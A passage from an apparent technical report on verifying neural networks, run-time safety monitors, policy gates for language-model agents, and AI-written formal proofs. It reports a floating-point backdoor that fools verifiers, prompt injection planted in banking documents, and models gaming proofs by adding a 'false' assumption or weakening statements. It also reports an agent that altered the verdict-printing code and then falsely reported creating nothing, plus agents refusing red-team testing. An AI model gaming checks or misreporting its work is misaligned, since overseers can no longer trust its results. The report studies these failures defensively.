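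Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a unit whose weights form a sum like the one above. The unit's output depends on the precision or order of addition the computer uses, and one of the possible values makes the network give wrong answers. Depending on the system, the same network classified either 98.11% or 0.11% of the test images correctly. One version, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

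Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that depends on precision. Of the backdoors that depend on the order of addition, all ten caught the easiest, six missed the next, and all ten missed the hardest. One of the eight systems on which the researchers ran the networks triggered the backdoor that six configurations missed. None triggered the hardest, so missing it is a theoretical weakness.

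These are deliberate attacks by someone who controls the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary networks. The method in question computes a number L that limits how fast the gap between the top class and any other class can change as the input changes. If the gap m at an input satisfies

m > L·ε

then no change of size ε or less can alter the answer. The certifier had a formal correctness proof and used exact arithmetic, so it made no rounding errors of its own. It assumed that the network made none either.

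Murray found certified inputs that three ordinarily trained image classifiers classified differently after a change of at most about two millionths, but a search at the sizes people normally certify found no test image with a false certificate. Murray then added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of the handwritten-digit network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. These two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but rounding leaves large errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered network on colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of the total.

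To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the network's output anywhere in the region and requires that much extra margin. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and took milliseconds per image. It lost few certificates except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements made before deployment recovered most of those lost. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

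Another approach is to verify the program that implements a network instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tries this with eight general-purpose verifiers for C code. Its 912 test programs range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and each has a known answer. One program checks SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which should never decrease as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 when x is about 15.000003.

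On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and Manino and colleagues conclude that they are not ready for this work.

Rounding probably poses little risk if the engineer trained the network in-house and has a proof with a comfortable margin. The risk is greater if the weights come from an outside supplier or the property only just holds. In either case, it helps to fix the hardware, library, precision and batch size. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if both use exactly the same order of operations and rounding. A library update can change that order, in which case the engineer would have to repeat the verification.

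### What a property can express

A verifier checks numerical conditions of the form "if the inputs lie in certain ranges, then the outputs satisfy certain inequalities." These conditions can express limits on an output, such as a range for the predicted life of an aircraft part, and monotonicity, meaning that a larger input never produces a smaller output. For images, the usual property is robustness, meaning that the network gives the same label to every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in a given photograph by at most ε.

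Nobody can express "this image shows a pedestrian" in this form. A robustness property avoids the problem by starting from one photograph labelled by a person, but the proof covers only close copies of that photograph. It usually does not cover an image of the same pedestrian a step further to the left, because that changes many pixels by a large amount. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, a verifier may even prove that the network misses the pedestrian in every close copy.

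Attaching a second network that generates images can let a verifier cover more realistic changes. The road-image networks in the competition have one input for the distance to a car and four for other features of the scene. They generate a picture and then estimate the distance from it. A verifier can check that the estimate stays close to the input distance for every setting within a small range. The estimate did not stay close enough in 12 of the 21 questions. Where the property holds, the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and someone still has to show that a real camera's pictures are similar.

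Verifying networks that classify text has the same problem. One set in the competition concerns small networks that could screen messages to a chatbot, for example by recognising when a user asks whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The developers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing the resulting points, and used the verifier to check whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. This is practical because the network has only about 4,000 parameters. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

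### The limit on size

Scaling verifiers beyond a few million units remains a challenge, according to Manino and colleagues. Memory is one reason. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs need about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any bounds. When they spread the weights over two graphics processors, peak memory fell by 34–39% and the bounds stayed identical. Splitting the calculation as well halved memory use, but on one six-layer network it shifted the bounds by more than 700, making them useless. During branch and bound, the tuned slopes for each unit take up most of the memory, so spreading the weights helps less.

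The method that Murray studied scales further because it needs only limits on the network's overall sensitivity, and other researchers have applied it to models with billions of parameters. But it verifies only robustness, and it may reject inputs that are in fact robust.

Solvers cannot yet verify whole language models. One obstacle is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A verifier that can only run the model and see its outputs would have to try all of them in the worst case, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. Alternatively, the permitted texts can be described by a rule, such as a grammar, that the verifier can analyse as a whole.

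A language model's calculation is also harder to bound than a ReLU network's. Its attention heads set how much each token draws on the others, and they multiply varying quantities together. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for a single head can be NP-hard with only two tokens. The paper also introduces a new way to bound a head. Across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, the new bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from linear bound propagation. A failed proof that uses linear bound propagation may therefore come from loose bounds and reveal little about the model.

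*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verifies single layers, mainly of GPT-2, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". The paper studies the simpler stand-in networks that researchers use to interpret a layer, and proves limits on how far a stand-in can depart from the real layer when synonyms replace words in a sentence. To verify a whole model, the paper proposes going block by block and showing that each block's outputs stay within the region already verified for the next. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the region that could be verified was still about five times too small.

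## Placing a rule-based check around a neural component at run time

A network that is too large to verify can still control a machine if another program checks its actions. The network proposes an action, a run-time monitor tests it against an explicit rule, and a simple backup controller takes over if the action breaks the rule. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can keep small enough to analyse. That argument holds even if the network is badly trained, as long as the network cannot interfere with the monitor or the backup.

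The arrangement has three main forms. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, the monitor switches the machine from an advanced controller to the backup. In shielding, the monitor blocks unsafe actions by a reinforcement learning program, which learns through trial and error. A policy filter checks a software agent's attempted actions, such as refunding a customer, against an organisation's written rules.

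### A braking example

A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its neural planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second. The monitor must calculate whether the car could still stop before the obstacle after doing so.

During the half second, the car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 m, so the car needs 54.35 m in total if it follows the proposal. If it brakes at once, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m.

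| Sensor reading | True gap | Monitor's decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | 60 m | Allow | The car can still stop, with 5.65 m to spare |
| 52 m | 52 m | Refuse and brake | The car stops 12 m short of the obstacle |
| 55 m | 45 m | Allow | The car hits the obstacle at about 9.7 m/s, even with full braking after the half second |

In the last case, immediate braking would have stopped the car with 5 m to spare. The monitor applied its rule correctly to a false reading.

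The rule must also account for what happens after the proposed action. A car 52 m from an obstacle can accelerate for half a second without hitting it, but the car is then 41.75 m away and needs 44.1 m to stop. A monitor that checked only that half second would allow a crash.

### What has to be proved

Call a state recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. For the car, a state is recoverable if the stopping distance v²/(2b) is less than the gap d. The proof has three parts:

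- The machine starts in a recoverable state.
- From any recoverable state, the backup keeps the machine in recoverable states.
- The monitor allows an action only if the machine will still be in a recoverable state afterwards, with no accident on the way.

Together these conditions show by induction, as at the railway junction, that the machine never leaves the recoverable states, so the backup is safe from every state in which the monitor can hand over to it. Braking meets the second condition because each metre the car travels shortens both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by one metre. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result.

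The switch from the network to the backup is the easiest part to get wrong. If the monitor triggers it only when the gap falls below 30 m, a car travelling at 20 m/s will not stop in time, even with working brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not need to do everything the network does. A backup that can only stop the car is enough, provided that stopping is safe.

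Few machines have a safety limit as simple as the braking distance v²/(2b). In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) balanced a pendulum with a neural controller and used stability theory to find a region from which the backup always recovers. This region may be smaller than the true one but never larger, so an error can only make the system switch to the backup earlier than necessary. For a small rover, they instead set limits on quantities such as speed and distance to obstacles, because it is hard to write equations that cover every unsafe situation.

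Another method is to simulate the backup during operation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats an aircraft's state as recoverable if a simulated backup manoeuvre stays within all limits for a fixed time and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. This avoids computing the whole recoverable region in advance, but the simulation has to finish in time for its result to be used.

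### What the guarantee assumes

If the engineer knows that the car's sensor is never wrong by more than 10 m, the monitor can subtract 10 m from every reading. It would then refuse the proposal at a reading of 55 m and prevent the crash. It would also refuse at a reading of 60 m, where the proposal may be safe.

The monitor also needs its own way of detecting obstacles, because the network may miss some. Bansal and colleagues use a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the equipment. Detection of low obstacles is therefore guaranteed only at close range, which limits the safe speed. If that range is 40 m, the car in the example must stay below 20 m/s, before allowing for any delay.

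**Timing.** With a true gap of 55 m, the monitor correctly allows the acceleration, but the car has only 0.65 m to spare. If the next braking command arrives 0.05 s late, the car travels another 1.05 m and hits the obstacle. The stopping formula must therefore include the longest possible delay in sensing, computing and braking.

Neural networks make delays harder to bound because graphics processors and their software are built for good average speed. Nesti and colleagues run the network in one isolated part of the computer and the monitor and backup controller in another, which also handles the sensors and the brakes or motors. If the network crashes or misses a deadline, the monitor switches to the backup. The researchers warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable, so the rule for returning to the network needs as much care as the rule for switching to the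 backup.

**Physical model.** Like the warehouse robot on spilled oil, the car may crash if it brakes less sharply than the proof assumes. The example also assumes that the obstacle stays still. Bansal and colleagues assume this too, and that the sensors and brakes work. Their guarantee still holds if the obstacle is a vehicle moving away, but not if the vehicle is crossing the road or approaching.

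### Shielding a learner

Suppose the gap is again 52 m, but the planner is still learning and can accelerate, hold its speed or brake. Accelerating needs 54.35 m, so the shield blocks it. Holding its speed for half a second needs 50 m, 10 m for the half second and 40 m to brake afterwards, so the learner may still choose to hold its speed or brake. A Simplex monitor would have handed control to the brake.

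*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the method, which generates the shield automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. The shield works with any learning algorithm because it depends only on the specification, the learner's inputs and outputs, and a simplified model of the surroundings. In most of the paper's experiments, learners also performed better with a shield. The main drawback is that someone has to supply the model of which actions are unsafe and when.

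A safety filter can prevent one kind of failure even when the driving policy it checks is poor. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a deliberately undertrained policy in four traffic scenarios. Without the filter, the policy hit the road boundary an average of 7 to 28.6 times per run, depending on the scenario. With the filter, which changes steering and speed only when the proposed action is unsafe, it did not hit the boundary in any of the 20 runs.

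Some shields have no proven backup. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one for a car merging onto a highway. It replaces an unsafe action with the available action that has the lowest predicted risk of bringing the car too close to another vehicle. This requires no retraining, but the least risky action may still be unsafe.

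### Flight tests

Singletary and colleagues tested their monitor on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of a network. The backup was a level 180-degree turn. Instead of switching abruptly, the system blended the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

Far inside the recoverable region λ is almost 0, and at its edge λ is 1. Pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the aircraft passed all 14 tests, although it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The monitor also began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit.

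The proof does not depend on what issues the commands, so the tests are relevant to neural controllers. But fourteen tests are too few to tell how rarely the monitor would fail. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, has let a neural network control a satellite in orbit, with "watchdog" software to switch to backup systems when the network approaches situations that nobody has verified.

### Driving tests

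In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, a neural driving system that failed to detect an obstacle in its lane crashed in all ten runs without a monitor and in none with one. When the undetected obstacle was harmlessly in the next lane, the car finished all ten runs without a monitor but only one with the basic monitor, which braked too readily.

Letting the monitor use the network's lane detection raised this to seven. The proof allows this because lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other. But both come from one network with the same inputs, so they might fail together, and the guarantee does not cover that case. In a separate test, the monitor sent the planner the obstacle's location and let it try again before braking. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

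*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives fuller figures for a rule-based check around a learned planner. The tests used simulated routes with rare hazards, such as animals crossing the road.

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route | Interventions per km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | none |
| With a rule-based check that brakes | 60.0% | 0.095 | not available |
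| With better detection of obstacles as well | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20.3 |

The check alone prevented nearly four-fifths of collisions but left more cars stuck. In the full system, a vision-language model proposes a manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing on one side, and the car carries it out only if it passes the rule check. This completed many more routes, but collisions almost tripled compared with simply braking, because the car kept moving in difficult places. The language model takes almost five seconds per request, while the rule check takes about 80 milliseconds for a batch of proposals, so only the rule check is fast enough for emergencies.

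The remaining collisions are the closest measure of missed violations. Poor perception explains only some of them, since the full system still had 0.110 collisions per route when the simulator supplied the true positions of objects. A path passes the rules mainly by scoring well enough on a mix of collision risk, lane keeping and progress, which is weaker than proving that the car can always stop.

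*AutoAgent0* also tested a standard safe-distance rule, which reduced the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6% on a smaller set. In these tests, the rule could not veto the planner's path, because a safety response replaced that path only if it scored higher. In one encounter with crossing animals, the rule required braking, but the system compared scores and kept the planner's path, and the car crashed.

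### Checking a software agent against a written policy

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that changes a booking. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) places a gate in front of these tools. For the airline policy "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the gate looks up the reservation and blocks the change if the fare is basic economy. It takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent cannot get past it by claiming that the customer has agreed.

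How an engineer words a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. "Refuse if the fare is basic economy" allows a tool call if the fare is unknown, while "allow only if the customer has confirmed" blocks it if no confirmation is recorded. The second form is safer, but it can leave the agent unable to proceed. One draft rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, which would have blocked the two tools it needed to identify customers.

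A language model translated the policy into the gate's rules, and violations were counted using a separate set of rules written by hand. The tests used simulated customers of an airline and a shop.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls refused | none | 226 | none | 208 |
| Calls to tools that change records | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
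| Violations among those calls | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Most refusals were for changes that the customer had not confirmed. The airline figure without the gate depends on how strictly one reads that requirement. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the figure falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, but the gate still reduces it to 2.6%. At the shop, 21 of the 40 missed violations involved two clauses that the gate had no rule for, including one on where refunds may go. The count also omits violations of any clause that the hand-written rules do not cover.

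The gate also made false refusals. Its basic-economy rule stopped customers from upgrading their cabin, even though the policy allows upgrades. Comparing the gate with the hand-written rules did not reveal this mistake because those rules contained it too.

A gate can help an agent complete tasks, because a forbidden change often ruins the task anyway and a refusal lets the agent try again. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found the same effect with a few small hand-written checks. The airline gain in the table could be due to chance, but the agent also became significantly more likely to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row. The two-point loss at the shop could also be due to chance.

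The checks reduce performance more on other tasks. In a banking test, attackers planted instructions in documents that the agent read. The gate blocked every attempt to pay the attackers' account, but in 8 of 288 trials the agent sent an unrequested payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the rules allowed. Without attacks, the gate lowered task success from 79.2% to 70.8%, partly because it blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. The loss reached 76 percentage points in settings where more of the legitimate work relies on details found in documents. *ProbGuard* (2025) reports a similar loss under strict monitoring, which lowered an agent's completion rate on physical tasks from 59.38% to 10.42%.

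The gate's only backup action is to refuse a call, which is not safe in every state. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight to book a better one, and the gate then refuses the new booking. Each decision follows the policy, but the customer has no flight. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that no current system reliably both blocks unsafe actions and completes whole tasks safely.

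One remedy is to check the whole plan before the agent makes its first call. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this, then uses the verified plan to guide the agent when the monitor blocks an action. Across several sets of tasks, its agent succeeded 1.7 times as often as the best alternatives and never violated the specified policies. In the flight example, a suitable specification would require the agent to secure the new booking before cancelling the old one.

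## Pairing a language model with a solver or a proof checker

A language model wrote the rules for the shop's gate but left out two clauses of the written policy, so the gate missed many violations. Engineers often use language models this way, to turn ordinary text into formulas that a solver can work on. They also have language models write programs and proofs, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. Mistakes matter much more in translation, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof, but a solver given the wrong formula correctly answers the wrong question, with no sign of the mistake in its answer.

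### One sentence with two readings

Suppose a shop has the policy "Refunds need a receipt or manager approval within 30 days", and a model has to translate it for a solver. Let r mean that the customer has a receipt, m that a manager has approved the refund, and t that at most 30 days have passed since the purchase. The time limit could apply to every refund or only to those that rely on a manager's approval, so there are two possible formulas:

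- Reading A: refund → (r ∨ m) ∧ t
- Reading B: refund → r ∨ (m ∧ t)

A customer with a receipt asks for a refund after 45 days, and no manager has approved it. The engineer gives the solver the policy, these facts and the statement that the shop pays the refund. The solver correctly returns "unsat" under reading A, which means the refund breaks the policy, and "sat" under reading B, which means the policy permits it.

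The word "need" is ambiguous too. Both formulas specify only what a refund requires, so a chatbot that refused every refund would never violate them. If the shop means to promise a refund to everyone who meets the conditions, the formula has to use "if and only if".

The model also has to translate the facts of each case. If a customer writes "I bought it last month and I have the confirmation email", the model has to decide whether an email counts as a receipt and whether "last month" means more than 30 days ago. A person can review the translated policy once, before it goes into use, but can't review the translated facts of every conversation in time.

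### Catching a wrong translation

One precaution is redundant translation, in which several models, or one model run several times, independently translate the same sentence into a formula. Formulas that look different can mean the same thing, so a solver compares them by searching for a case that one allows and another forbids. For the refund policy, it finds a customer with a receipt whose purchase was more than 30 days ago. The readings differ only in cases of this kind, so the engineer can simply ask the shop's owner whether a customer with a receipt gets a refund on day 45.

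Redundant translations don't help when they share a mistake. If three translations were each independently wrong 10% of the time, all three would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if the sentence's wording causes the same mistake in all three, the figure stays at 10%. A second translation by a person doesn't always help either, since the hand-written rules for testing the airline gate contained the same mistake about cabin upgrades as the gate.

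Another precaution is a round-trip paraphrase, in which a model translates the formula back into English for comparison with the original. Reading B might come back as "A customer with a receipt can have a refund at any time; without one, a manager must approve it within 30 days." A shop owner who meant reading A would notice the words "at any time". The paraphrasing model should not have access to the original sentence, because it might copy the ambiguous wording, and the comparison would then miss the error.

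Anything important still needs human review. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by Succinct, a company that develops cryptographic proof software, describes using the language model to formalise a cryptographic protocol. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. Succinct had Claude build a document that showed the formal text beside the English, which made review much easier. A full protocol can still require someone to read a thousand lines of formal statements.

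If the meaning of a message stays unclear, the program should not guess. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes a prototype assistant for passport renewals that looks up each message in a table of meanings. If no entry matches, or several do, the message gets no meaning and cannot justify an action. The framework does not work out what prose means, so the developers of each application must supply the table.

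A correct result can go out of date before the agent acts on it. In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an agent checks a passport application and records that it is ready, and then the applicant edits a required field. The agent's context still contains the record of the successful check, but that record applies to the earlier draft. Likewise, a refund that a solver approves on day 29 breaks reading A if the agent pays it on day 32. The agent should therefore repeat the check immediately before it acts.

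### Measured accuracy and Amazon's 99%

Language models are now good at translating short, self-contained problems into formal specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a benchmark in which a model must write specifications and verified programs in Lean. It wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems, but CLEVER's own scoring, which compares each specification with a reference version, confirmed them for only 81.3% of the problems. An engineer with a new policy has no reference version, so can only check whether the specification is arguably valid.

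These problems are also tidier than most company policies or engineering requirements. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) note in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* that it is difficult to derive formal properties automatically from requirements written in natural language. In their system, SpecVerify, a language model writes the properties and a verifier checks them.

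The best-known commercial product of this kind is Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which test a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. A language model first translates the policy into variables and rules, which the customer can inspect and test. Models then translate each question and answer into the same variables, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or does neither. When Amazon made it generally available in August 2025, the company advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy".

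"Up to" makes this a best case rather than an average. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), a paper by Amazon researchers, reports soundness above 99% on its benchmarks, meaning that the system almost never confirmed a statement that did not follow from the policy. The system achieved this by formalising the same text several times and checking whether the results were equivalent.

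A high soundness figure doesn't measure how many correct answers the system fails to confirm. It also doesn't measure how many wrong answers get through, because that depends partly on how many the chatbot gives. If the chatbot gives 500 wrong answers a day and the system confirms 1% of them, five go out each day with a mark of approval. And if the customer approved reading B of a refund policy when the shop meant reading A, the system will confirm wrong answers about late refunds every time, even if it translates the conversations accurately.

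### When the model writes the proof

When a language model writes a proof, the work usually goes as follows:

1. A person states what the program must do and reviews the formal version of that statement.
2. The model writes the program, the proof or both.
3. The proof checker accepts the proof or reports the step that failed.
4. The model uses the error message to try again, until the checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out.

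Nobody has to trust the model, because the proof checker tests every step and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how. A valid proof found after 999 failed attempts is as good as one written by an expert. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof scripts one of the best uses of language models. The argument requires the checker to be sound, and proof checkers have had bugs. It also requires the statement being proved to be the right one.

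In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) closely combine language models with a proof checker. They trained small models to suggest the next step of a proof about seL4, and Isabelle tries each suggestion. If a step fails, a program tries to repair it, for instance by keeping the facts the model chose but applying them with a different proof command. Other tools look for counterexamples to whatever remains to be proved, and the search abandons any partial proof for which they find one. If the search gets stuck, an automatic prover tries to finish the proof.

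The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark, whereas an earlier project that trained language models for the same task had proved 88 of 1,077. When experts worked with the system, it reduced their proof-writing effort by an average of 71.1%. However, seL4's developers had already written all the theorem statements, which the checker cannot test.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

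The largest demonstration so far is by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests widely used software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs (fuzzing).

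This choice gave the team ready-made specifications. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library, and a fuzzer tries to find inputs that cause a crash. It can test only a small share of possible inputs, since even four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values. Claude turned the tests into statements about every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests and establish that the program exits normally for any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

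In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, about a thousand times as much as the main proofs of seL4. No person could read it all, so the proof assistant Rocq checked it. The proofs are about machine instructions rather than source code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct.

Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists several:

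- a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory
- a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory
- a read outside the permitted memory that depended on the order of operations on open files
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files
- a logic error that let someone bypass a restriction on loading files

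Fuzzers tend to use small inputs that run quickly, so they can miss faults that a proof can find, such as the one in the image decoder. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected software.

Anthropic states that verified software can still have bugs, because each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The programs were single-threaded and statically linked, meaning that each contained all the library code it needed. They were compiled for RISC-V processors and ran in a mathematical model of Linux. The proof does not cover the same library compiled for a different processor, because the instructions are different. A proof that a library never crashes also does not show that it works correctly, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would pass.

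### An easier statement or an extra assumption

A model that cannot prove the required statement may prove an easier one. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is trivial. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

An added assumption can do even more damage. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model that inserts the assumption "false" can prove any statement. Philipp cites an academic project in which a model learned to do this, and an industrial report of a coding agent that used an assumption to suppress failures in a proof and still reported success. These shortcuts work even if the checker has no bugs, because proof languages deliberately let authors leave gaps while they work. Training or instructions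 that reward a passing verdict encourage the model to use these shortcuts.

Philipp's own system, in which AI agents write checkers for solvers' answers, has several defences. Reviewers approve a specification before any agent implements it, and the system then blocks the implementing agents from editing it. A separate tool checks every assumption and gap in the proofs against a list of permitted ones. Another agent reruns all the checks from a clean copy, so that no agent's report about its own work counts as evidence.

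To test these defences, Philipp planted defects of several kinds and counted how many got through. The results for four kinds were poor at first:

| Planted defect | Number tried | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change to an approved specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden assumption or gap in a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the trusted code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

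The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Philipp designed the repairs for these same defects. Philipp had first tried to use AI agents as attackers, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Before stopping, one agent changed the code that prints the verdict, but wrote in its final report that it had created nothing.

A specification can be wrong even if no one can edit it later. For example, agents in Philipp's project wrote a formal description of one of the languages that a verification tool uses internally. The description failed four of six independent reviews, although it fully passed the project's automatic validation every time. Reviewers found the faults by constructing counterexamples.

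Mathematicians can often compare a statement with a trusted original. Anthropic describes how a team of AI agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents could have proved an easier theorem, such as the case n = 3 alone, under the same name, so a program confirmed that their statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms, so the agents had not added one of their own.

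Most software has no such original to compare with. The model can infer the specification from the code instead, but an experiment with known bugs suggests that it then misses many of them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four programs containing 21 bugs that each violated some rule of the program. The model tried to prove informally that the code obeyed the rule, and the places where the proof failed pointed to bugs. It found 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule.

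The model may have memorised some of these bugs from its training data, but that would not easily explain the difference between the two results. Supplying the right rule also gives a large hint about where to look, so the experiment does not isolate the effect on proof. Even so, a model that derives a specification from faulty code may well describe the fault as intended behaviour, and a proof checker would then accept the proof.

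*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) distinguishes finding bugs from establishing correctness. It discusses an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Someone can reproduce a bug found this way, so it is real no matter who wrote the specification. If the process finds no bug, that is little evidence that the software is correct until a person has checked what the model specified.

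### Faults outside the proof: lean-zip

A program can still fail when its proof is valid and its specification is correct but incomplete. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proofs of its correctness in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 GB and then decompressing the result returns the original data.

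*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt by the blogger kirancodes to break lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that nothing in the code would reveal that it had been verified, then gave it to a Claude agent with a set of testing tools. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, but it did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

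The less serious bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the program requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file could therefore list a size of several exabytes and crash the program. The standard unzip program checks the figure first.

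The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read in far more data, which overwrites neighbouring memory. Another 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the blogger wrote.

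Neither bug made a theorem false, because Lean's proofs assume the runtime is correct and the compression theorem does not cover ZIP archives. The proofs seem to have worked where they applied, since the fuzzers found little there. The case is a good argument for fuzzing verified software, particularly the parts that read untrusted files. It also shows that software called "verified" should come with a list of the parts the proofs cover.

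Ethereum Foundation researchers give such a list for verifying a program that produces cryptographic proofs. Besides Lean's runtime, they have to trust the official description of the processor, the theorem statements and their assumptions, and the tools that translate the program into Lean. They have to trust these tools because the proof is about the translated version. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) use similar tools to translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where two AI systems complete the proofs.

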